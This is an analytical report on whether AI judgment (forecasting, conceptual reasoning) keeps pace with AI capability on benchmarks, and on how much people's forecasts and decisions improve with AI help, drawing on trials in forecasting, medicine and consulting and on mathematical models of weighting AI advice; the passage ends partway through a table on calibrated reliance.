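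The date when AI catches up with humans also depends on how far behind it started, as well as how fast it improves. In January 2026, superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. At 0.015 points a year, AI would need a little over a year to catch up. If superforecasters had been better by another 0.030 points, AI would have needed two more years at the same speed. Comparing dates across subjects therefore assumes that the human standards are equally demanding, and there is no good way to check whether a superforecaster is as good at forecasting as an Epoch AI employee is at designing graphics.

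Small samples also make the date earlier, because a test with few human answers, such as the market half of ForecastBench, is less likely to detect a remaining gap.

### How far has AI come from chance to the ceiling?

Another way to compare tests is to measure each one's yearly gain as a share of the distance between random guessing (0%) and the best possible score (100%).

The clearest contrast comes from Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI revised the problems between those dates, so a fairer starting point is the 20% that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from October 2025, scores on the revised set. The gain from that score is about 78 points in 11 months.

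On ForecastBench, the distance from always answering 50% to perfect foresight is 0.25 Brier points, so an improvement of 0.015 is 6% of it.

The best CRI score in August was 73.6, which is 81% of the way from random guessing to the estimated ceiling of about 91. Cooper and colleagues describe the rise as roughly linear since late 2024. If models had been guessing randomly then, the best score would have risen by about half that distance each year. They were already somewhat better than random, so the true rate must be lower.

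| Test | What it measures | Recorded change | Share of the distance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (revised) | Capability | 20% to 97.6% in 11 months | About 85% |
| CRI | AI judgment | Roughly linear rise to 73.6 | Less than about 50% |
| ForecastBench | AI judgment | 0.117 to 0.102 in a year | 6% |

The ECI and the time horizon aren't in the table because neither has a maximum.

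Mathematics is far ahead by this measure, but all these figures depend on where the scale begins and ends. Perfect foresight is impossible, so 6% understates the improvement in forecasting. If the scale ends at the superforecasters' score of 0.085, the same improvement is 9%. On the Brier Index, which uses the square root of the score, it is only 4.5%.

The choice of zero point matters even more. On ForecastBench's market questions, copying the market price scores 70.93 on the Brier Index. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters scored 4.67 points above that and Cassi's system 5.67 points above it. Cassi's system beat the superforecasters by 4% if zero is set at the score for always answering 50%, and by 21% if it is set at the score for copying the market.

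ForecastBench shows either steady progress or almost none over two years, depending on what is measured. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026 and measured how much the models added to what the market price already revealed, rather than how accurate they were. That amount stayed near zero and did not increase for larger models, while superforecasters added far more in the one round with human data. The preprint has only that round for comparison, and it came out in June, before the results for the Cassi system that later outranked the superforecasters. But its measure is the right one for a government with access to a good prediction market, which needs to know what AI would add.

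The spread of difficulty within a test also affects how fast scores rise. Suppose two benchmarks have a difficulty of 161 on the ECI scale, but one has a slope of 0.4 and the other a slope of 0.1. If the best model's ECI rises from 154 to 168 in a year, the formula above gives an increase from 6% to 94% on the steep benchmark and from 33% to 67% on the shallow one, for the same gain in capability. A benchmark tends to be steep when its questions are about equally hard. Tier 4 contains only extremely hard problems, so some of the rapid rise in its scores may come from its design.

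The best score on the revised Tier 4 is now 100%, so the benchmark can't record any further progress. Over the next year, scores on both judgment tests could easily rise faster than Tier 4 scores, which would reverse this method's result even if AI improves more at mathematics than at anything else.

### Does judgment match what capability predicts?

A third approach is to use the ECI to test whether a model does better or worse on a particular kind of work than its general capability would predict.

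Epoch AI already scores mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. If general ECI rises 14 points a year, Astra's mathematics was about three and a half months ahead of its general level, and its software engineering was nearly two months behind. Months of general progress are probably the closest thing to a common unit for comparing domains. There is no equivalent index for judgment, but one could combine forecasting and conceptual reasoning benchmarks in the same way.

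Such a score could hide the lag it was meant to detect. If every model improved slowly at judging arguments, the fitted curve would be shallow, and the average model would still score what the curve predicted. Epoch AI also scales its domain scores to match the general index. Astra's 170 therefore shows that it is unusually good at mathematics for a model of its general ability, not that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at other things.

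A better test would fit the curve only to models from before September 2024, then check where reasoning models fall relative to it. If the new training improved mathematics and code but not judgment, reasoning models should score below the old curve on judgment tests. The main difficulty would be finding enough older models that score better than chance.

Comparisons between individual models provide weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 on the CRI despite a slightly lower ECI score (161.6 versus 162.5). But that ECI gap equals only about three weeks of progress, and each score's 90% interval is nearly six points wide or wider, so the result is not clear evidence that judgment and capability are diverging.

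GPT-4.5 is a more striking exception. It was the best AI model on ForecastBench in October 2025, although its ECI is only 138. o3, which OpenAI released two months after GPT-4.5, has an ECI of 147. But GPT-4.5 beat its predicted score partly because the test gave it credit for repeating market prices.

Newer models could allow a cleaner comparison. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These models come from three companies with different training methods. If they score very differently on judgment tests, judgment must depend on more than general capability. The CRI scores published in August predate all four models.

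### Will judgment improve by default?

One interpretation is that better judgment comes with general capability, so developers don't need to aim for it. The ECI and the CRI have both climbed steadily since late 2024. AI forecasting has improved faster than its trend suggested, reaching parity about four months before the projected date.

This reading is plausible, but the correlation only weakly supports it. Any two things that rise steadily over the same two years will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. The forecasting gains also didn't happen entirely by default, since the top system, Cassi's, relied on a scaffold built specifically for forecasting.

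The opposite reading is that training improves models most on tasks where feedback is easy to get. Cooper and colleagues argue that current training needs plenty of data and reliable signals about whether the model did well. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times while software checks each answer. A forecast about next year's election can be checked only once, after the election, and an argument about free will has no result to check. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in capability roughly coincided with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. If reinforcement learning produced most of the recent gains, they should be largest on tasks where success is easiest to recognise.

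METR's Frontier Risk Report for February to March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues cite, found that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify and they can try many approaches. The feedback explanation predicts this pattern. But the best ECI score has since risen by around 15 points, about a year's worth of progress, so the finding may not describe today's agents.

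Recent tests of real work suggest the same, though less directly. The best models get full marks on Tier 4 but only about two-thirds on Epoch AI's office tasks. Hong and colleagues note that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Their own tasks require models to gather context and use several tools as well as use judgment, so poor judgment is only one possible reason for the lower scores. Performance on this kind of work also seems to be improving. When Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed every task he gave it.

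In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes what the remaining weakness can look like in a very capable model. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, which he thought would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless course website with tests, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but never noticed one itself. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's judgment, his instructions or a difference in taste, and that uncertainty makes weaknesses like this hard to benchmark.

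The feedback explanation seems more convincing to me as an account of where AI is strong.

The best models are nearly perfect at mathematics that software can check, about level with the best people at forecasts that can be checked against events, and still short of expert agreement on arguments that can't be checked either way. But we would see the same ordering if judgment improved by default and lagged capability by a year, so the ordering can't show whether the gap between them is growing.

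Even a constant delay between capability and judgment would matter more now than it used to. A one-year delay would have left judgment 6 points behind when the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year, but would leave it 14 points behind now that the score rises by 14 points a year.

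## How much better do people forecast and decide with AI help?

People usually forecast and decide better with AI help than without it. But when researchers test the AI on its own, it often does better than the people it was helping. A few studies that tested weaker and stronger models in the same experiment suggest that stronger models save people time but don't always improve the quality of their work.

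Few studies can show whether a person using AI does better than the AI alone, because most don't test the AI by itself. Only about 9% of the results on generative AI that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2026 included such a test.

### A forecasting experiment from 2023

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people in November 2023 to predict six figures for the following month. These included the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots:

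- GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates and weigh the evidence on both sides
- GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates
- DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts

Participants had to send their chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as much as they liked. Nobody worked without a chatbot, so the experiment measures the benefit of a strong model that gives forecasts over a weak one that doesn't. This may differ from the benefit of AI help over no AI help.

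The researchers scored each forecast by its distance from the true figure, divided by the spread of errors in the comparison group so that the six questions would count about equally. Lower scores are better.

| Questions | Weak model (comparison group) | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Bitcoin question only | 1.92 | 2.02 | 1.41 |
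| The other five | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Both GPT-4-Turbo assistants made people's forecasts more accurate, by 24% to 28% in the published version of the study (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025). The overconfident assistant helped about as much as the superforecasting one, although its own forecasts were worse on all six questions.

That near-tie depends on one question about the Bitcoin network's computing power. The superforecasting assistant's forecast was 49% too low and the overconfident assistant's was 57% too high, but people did better with the overconfident one. Without this question, the published gains are 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. The researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than their planned analysis. Still, it shows that we can learn little from six questions about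 which kind of advice is better, however many people answer them.

Even without the Bitcoin question, bad advice helped participants more than the weak model did. As Xu and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. Many participants may have had no idea of the right order of magnitude. The overconfident assistant overestimated the number of commercial flights by 46%, but people who used it had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 in the comparison group. A figure that is wrong by half can still be much better than a wild guess, though it would be less useful to someone who already knew the subject.

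The gains were also less clear for the crowd than for individuals. The superforecasting assistant made little difference to the accuracy of the group's median forecast (an error of 0.49, compared with 0.52 for the comparison group). Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant made the median worse, with an error of 0.26 compared with 0.13. A median already removes many individual errors, so an organisation that combines many people's forecasts may gain less from giving each of them an assistant.

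An earlier study had found that GPT-4 on its own forecast no better than answering 50% to every question. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore thought that people were adding a lot to the model, but warned that this might be temporary. They noted that in chess, a human partner could make a key difference to a computer from about 1994 to 2004, after which computers became much stronger than people. AI forecasting has improved so much since 2023 that it now matters at least as much whether people can improve on the AI's forecasts as whether AI helps people forecast.

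### Copying, confirming and reasoning

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The 30 questions came from live Polymarket contracts on economics, business and international relations, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI and 14 had access to one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Team members worked together, but each entered their own forecasts.

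Ming then grouped the people with AI by how they had worked. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own, "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The Brier scores below are multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% scores 25, and lower is still better.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
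|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| People who copied the AI | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used it to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

The people who reasoned with the AI scored better than any of the four models alone. Ming writes that they "matched or exceeded" the market, but their score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5, so "matched" is fairer. The people who wanted confirmation did worse on average than if they had answered 50% every time.

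These differences don't show that reasoning with AI causes better forecasts. Ming classified people's styles afterwards, and those who reasoned with the AI also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking, so they might have forecast well anyway. There were only nine of them, and because people worked in teams of three, they may have come from as few as three teams.

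Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't avoids the problem of sorting people afterwards. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, compared with 14.7 for people without it, so access to AI made little difference overall. People would have done far better by submitting the AI's own forecasts, which scored 5.5. Even those whom Ming classed as copying the AI scored 10.4, so they can't have copied it exactly.

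Ming also tried to encourage reasoning by giving another 30 people a small model that withheld answers and asked questions instead. Of these, 30% reasoned with the AI, up from 21% in the main study, but with such small groups the increase could easily be due to chance. People who would otherwise have copied the answers scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. Users hated the tool and rated it about 1 or 2 out of 10. Ming is preparing a larger replication that will try to assign the styles instead of only observing them.

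### Can people improve on AI forecasts?

The participants in both experiments were mostly ordinary people, and skilled forecasters may use AI better. The professionals in Metaculus contests are free to use AI, and they no longer clearly beat the best bots. But Metaculus has no group of professionals barred from using AI, so we can't tell from its results how much AI helped them.

A formula can also combine two forecasts, so that nobody has to decide case by case how far to trust the AI. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, start from an existing forecast, which may come from a market, a human crowd or a statistical model. They then move it part of the way toward a language model's forecast:

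combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

They estimate λ from questions whose outcomes are already known. Suppose a market gives each of many events a 70% chance, a model gives each a 45% chance, and 60% of them happen. The model is off by 15 percentage points and the market by 10. But if λ is 0.4, the combined forecast is 70% + 0.4 × (45% − 70%) = 60%, which matches how often the events happen. A weaker forecaster can therefore improve a stronger one's forecasts if it tends to disagree in the right direction.

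Tiwari and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on 4,974 questions with four open-weight models that could not search the web. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but the combination's was 3.35% better (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). This was a backtest, so some answers may have been in the models' training data. The models' corrections were smaller in markets with more traders, which fits earlier evidence that language models add little to a good market price.

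The benefit fell by about half when the models saw the existing forecast before making their own. This suggests that people should also write down a forecast before looking at the AI's, so that their own information isn't lost. However, Tiwari and colleagues tested this only on models.

A market is another way to combine forecasts. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside computer programs on whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. They had trained the programs, which were not language models, on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications. Markets with both people and programs did at least as well as markets with programs alone in four of the six fields, but worse in marketing and education. With only five findings per field, those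 exceptions may be noise.

### When the AI is stronger than the person

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covers other kinds of judgment besides forecasting. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI systems that predate today's language models. People with AI did better than people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

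Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, single out a reversal within that average:

| Better performer when working alone | Combination compared with that performer |
|---|---|
| Person | g = +0.46 |
| AI | g = −0.54 |

Adding AI improved on the person's work when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. If this pattern still holds, people will add value on fewer tasks as AI improves, unless they learn to work with it differently.

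But the reversal comes from comparing different experiments, and the ones where the AI was stronger may also have differed in other ways. For example, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) stresses that the losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where a person must choose between answers, as in the earlier hotel review example.

The 2026 meta-analysis found similar averages for generative AI, and it shares almost no studies with the older one. It also found that people gained more from AI when the AI was better than they were. This is compatible with the reversal, because people can improve a lot with AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone.

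There is less evidence for the loss than the number of papers suggests, because only 54 experiments tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The average uplift of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. That can happen when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results, although another check found no sign of missing studies.

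Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both measures. This finding was exploratory and the studies differed in many ways, so dividing tasks this way is a promising idea to test but does not yet justify reorganising a workplace.

### Trials among doctors

Doctors often have to diagnose patients from incomplete evidence, and medicine has produced some of the best trials of AI-assisted judgment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 that made both comparisons. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The researchers graded their answers and their reasoning, including the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

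Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to knowledge that would have improved their answers, but they didn't manage to use it.

Other trials have found much larger gains. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. The students' first answer was correct 77.5% of the time with the model and 32.4% without it. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were.

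Experienced specialists can also benefit from AI help. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Physicians | Correct before AI advice | Correct after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 27 with intermediate experience | 42% | 69% |
| 15 senior | 59% | 83% |

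With AI help, the less experienced group did better than the senior physicians had done without it. However, this was not a randomised trial, and everyone saw the same cases twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

How the AI presents its advice also matters. In an experiment on radiology cases, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the model's standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 11.8), and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0). Either gain could be due to chance.

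These studies used different models, cases and doctors, so they don't show that AI help has improved since 2024. People also don't always gain much from an AI that outperforms them. The physicians in the 2024 trial scored well below GPT-4 and gained almost nothing from its help, while the students, who also knew much less than the AI, gained more.

The meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone in trials that tested both. AI improved the quality of clinical documentation, but factual error rates were still about 26–36%. The three studies that measured time found no overall saving.

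### Consultants, analysts and managers

In business, AI can improve people's performance on one task and worsen it on another. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, run with the Boston Consulting Group. According to Margondai and colleagues, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on work that the AI could do well. On a task just beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The two kinds of task seemed about equally difficult, so consultants could not easily tell when to distrust the AI. These figures, from 2023, compare people using AI to people without it, not to the AI alone.

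A later trial made both comparisons for 13 language models, using one design. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of the models or none. The models differed in release date and in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Participants spent about 26 minutes on each task, such as evaluating contracts with suppliers or interpreting the results of a business experiment. Experts in each profession graded the work from 0 to 7.

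Merali also had experts grade the models' own answers to the tasks that needed only analysis and writing. The assisted grades below are approximate.

| Model | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0–6.0 | 4.3 |

People using weaker models did better than either people alone or the models alone. People using the strongest models did just as well as people using weaker ones, but far worse than the strongest models did alone. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the AI's grade when working alone by about half a point, while the grades of people using it did not measurably change (p = 0.85).

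This is the same reversal as in the 2024 meta-analysis, but the evidence is stronger because the tasks were the same and people were randomly assigned to models. The uplift was about 0.8 points and didn't grow when the AI improved.

The flat trend is uncertain because only a few dozen people used each model, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Pay might explain part of the trend. A grade of 5 doubled a participant's pay, but a 6 or 7 earned nothing more, so participants had no financial reason to aim higher. Pay can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants with the strongest models averaged below 5 and would often have earned the bonus by submitting the AI's answer unchanged.

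Each year of progress in the models reduced the time people took by about 8%. Participants seem to have saved time rather than done better work, which is valuable to a busy analyst but doesn't help a mayor who needs the right answer.

### Do better models always stop helping?

Other evidence suggests that assisted work can improve as models improve. In an earlier trial with the same kind of design, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or none. For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The two trials used different tasks and models, so it isn't clear why quality rose in only one of them. Translation is mostly a skill, so the 2025 trial is more relevant to judgment.

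People can sometimes add a lot even to a model that outperforms them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They answered some questions alone, then others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Correct when working alone | Estimated gain for people using it |
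|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 24 points |

People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which is the opposite of what the averages in the meta-analyses suggest. But GPT-4o's advantage over Llama mostly disappeared when people used the models. GPT-4o alone scored 32 points higher than Llama alone, but its users gained only about 8 points more than Llama's users, and the margins of error on the two gains overlap.

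Conversation may explain part of this success. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older dataset, in which 1,621 people received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not reply. In that dataset, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. But the physicians in the 2024 trial could also question GPT-4, and they still gained almost nothing.

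Some people also worked better with AI than others. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to work with AI separately from their ability to work alone, and the two were only moderately correlated (0.64 at most). People who were better at inferring what information the AI had benefited more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. Ming's pilot had similar results. Among people working alone, those who did well on tests of cognitive ability forecast much better. Among people working with AI, those test scores had almost no relationship to how well they forecast, and perspective-taking was a better predictor.

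People may get better at working with AI as they practise, or they may become careless. Most trials can't show which happens. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with help from an algorithm. More than half were in medicine, and only 51 of the 274 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. A doctor's results may be very different on their five-hundredth case with an AI than on their first, and the average from a short trial mostly reflects the early cases.

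One proposal is to separate the immediate effect of first getting AI help from the habituation effect, which is how much that immediate effect changes once people are used to the help. To measure both, researchers would give some participants the AI from the start, introduce it to others at different times, and never give it to a third group.

This would also help researchers track assisted judgment as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes a planned project called ECONbench, in which a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts will complete standard tasks each time a company releases a major model. ECONbench could track assisted work as capability benchmarks already track AI alone. But the panel will gain experience with AI as the models improve. If its results improve, researchers will need a group that keeps using an older model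 to tell whether the new models or the extra practice caused the improvement.

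## Why do better AI systems not always lead to better human decisions?

Better AI advice improves a decision only if the person uses it well, and the best way to use it changes as the AI improves. People may give the advice the wrong weight, count the same evidence twice, or stop looking for evidence of their own. Mathematical models show how each of these problems can cancel some or all of the benefit of a better AI. There is less evidence about how much these problems matter in real decisions.

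### The cost of always splitting the difference

Suppose a mayor and an AI system each estimate how high a river will rise, and the mayor always uses the average of the two estimates. Neither estimate is too high or too low on average. The mayor's error variance, which is the average squared error, is 1. The AI's is also 1 at first, and then a new model cuts it to 0.25. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on some of the same rain gauges.

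If h is the mayor's typical error (the square root of the error variance), a is the AI's, and r is the correlation, the error variance of the average is:

(h² + a² + 2rha) / 4

| | Old AI | New AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1 | 0.25 | −75% |
| Average of mayor and AI | 0.75 | 0.4375 | −42% |

Averaging was the best thing the mayor could do with the old AI. With the new one, the average is more accurate than before but less accurate than the AI's own estimate.

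The mayor could do better by changing the weights. The best weight for the mayor's estimate is:

(a² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

This gives the mayor's estimate a weight of 50% with the old AI and zero with the new one. The weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the AI's typical error to the person's (r = a/h), and with the new AI both are 0.5. If the AI improves further, the best weight becomes negative, so the mayor should shift the AI's estimate slightly away from their own. If the errors were uncorrelated, the best weight on the mayor's estimate would still be 20% with the new AI, and the combined error variance would be 0.20. A much less accurate person can therefore still improve an AI's estimate, provided they make different mistakes.

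### When the AI's reliability is uncertain

The mayor can calculate the best weights only if they know how reliable the AI is. That is hard to learn when floods are rare and a new model may arrive before anyone has enough results to judge the old one. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI without knowing this. They assume the person knows how good their own estimates are and how closely the AI's estimates resemble them, but not how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth.

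Giving the AI some weight is sure to reduce the person's average squared error if, and only if:

γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H)

Here H is the person's estimate and θ is the truth. The other terms are:

- γ, the largest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's that the person considers possible (covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together)
- δ, the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that the person considers possible
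- Var(H | θ) / Var(H), the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise

The condition requires the errors shared by the person and the AI to be small compared with how much the AI's estimates move with the truth in the worst case. People with noisier estimates can tolerate more shared error because they have more to gain. Since the person in this model is well calibrated, the condition also means that, even in the worst case, the AI's estimates must move with the truth more than they move with the person's estimates. If the errors are negatively correlated, any AI that is sure to be at least slightly informative meets the condition.

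In practice, Byun and Wilder found that AI and human errors were positively correlated. In 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation between GPT-5-mini's errors and those of human forecasters was 0.216. On ForecastBench, the correlation between GPT-5's errors and people's was 0.963, but this figure is suspect. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by always answering 50%, although superforecasters did far better than that in the benchmark's own results. If the data recorded some outcomes incorrectly, people and GPT-5 would appear to make the same mistakes. Errors on yes-or-no questions also tend to be correlated because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster.

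Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. Only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation between the model's errors and people's. In that attempt, they told GPT-5-mini to give "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On the survey experiments, the model's error was 23% higher than with the standard prompt, but the error of the combined human and AI forecasts was 4% lower. Such a small gain could be noise, but it illustrates how a less accurate model can be more useful when combined with human forecasts.

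### Counting the same evidence twice

People who know how reliable an AI is can still misuse its advice if they forget that it relies partly on evidence they already have. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

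*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models the effects of mistaking shared information for new information. Suppose a doctor has 12 equally informative clues about a patient, plus general medical knowledge worth as much as another 12. The AI has the same general knowledge and a set of clues, two-thirds of which the doctor already has, but the doctor treats all of the AI's clues as new. The table gives the error variances, scaled so that general knowledge alone has a variance of 1.

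| AI's clues | Clues the doctor already has | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 18 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The weakest AI makes the doctor slightly less accurate, because the doctor gains one new clue but counts two old ones twice. The middle AI adds enough new clues to outweigh the double counting. The strongest AI has all the doctor's clues and six more, so adding the doctor's opinion to its estimate counts the doctor's clues twice and can only make the estimate worse.

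The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If λ is below 1/2, even a weak AI helps. If λ is above 1/2, the AI harms the person's judgment until the number of its clues exceeds (2λ − 1) times the value of everything the person knows. In the example, that is 1/3 × 24, or 8 clues. Above about 13 clues, the AI does better alone. If the overlap were more than three-quarters, the doctor and the AI together would never do better than the better of the two alone.

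Better models don't necessarily reduce the overlap between the AI's clues and the doctor's. If each new model draws more clues from the same source, such as medical records, the share that the doctor already has stays about the same. The AI alone eventually does best, unless people learn to allow for the overlap. A person who allowed for it perfectly would never do worse after seeing the AI's advice. The overlap could change if AI systems gained access to new kinds of evidence.

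The model leaves out the radiologists' other mistake, which was giving the AI too little weight. That mistake would reduce the double counting, but it would also waste some of the new clues.

### When good advice stops the search for evidence

Doctors can add to the clues they have by ordering more tests. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that accurate advice can lead to worse decisions by making further tests seem not worth the effort. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients who may have one of three conditions. Not treating a patient has a value of 0.

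| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | +3 |
| Mild | 30% | +1 |
| One that treatment makes worse | 60% | −3 |

Without AI, the doctor runs tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 per patient on average. Subtracting 0.244 for the time and effort the doctor spends on the tests leaves 0.120.

Now an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Among the rest, a test could only find mild cases, where treatment is worth much less, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, even though the AI was never wrong. Patients with mild cases that the tests would have caught are worse off.

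The doctor in this example saves all the effort of testing and ends up better off, at 0.300 instead of 0.120, so they aren't making a mistake. A hospital that cares about the doctor's time might approve, but the patients probably wouldn't.

More informative advice can make decisions worse before it makes them better. If the AI flagged severe cases on only some days, the average value would fall as those days became more common. It would rise again if the AI also identified the other conditions, up to 0.6 with perfect information. Chen and colleagues prove that this harm cannot occur when there are only two possible conditions.

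The 17.6% comes from invented numbers, but people do seem to react this way. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This doesn't show that their decisions got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that, to find out, organisations record both the tests and searches people carry out after seeing AI advice and their final choices.

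### Showing people when to rely on the AI

One remedy is to help people follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which is called calibrated reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to do this with university students. The questions were chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

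In the first comparison, 100 students solved visual puzzles. Those working alone got 24.6% right, and those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. In an earlier study with 27 students, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

Explanations worked much better on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

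| What students saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| AI's answer and its probabilities | 47.0% |
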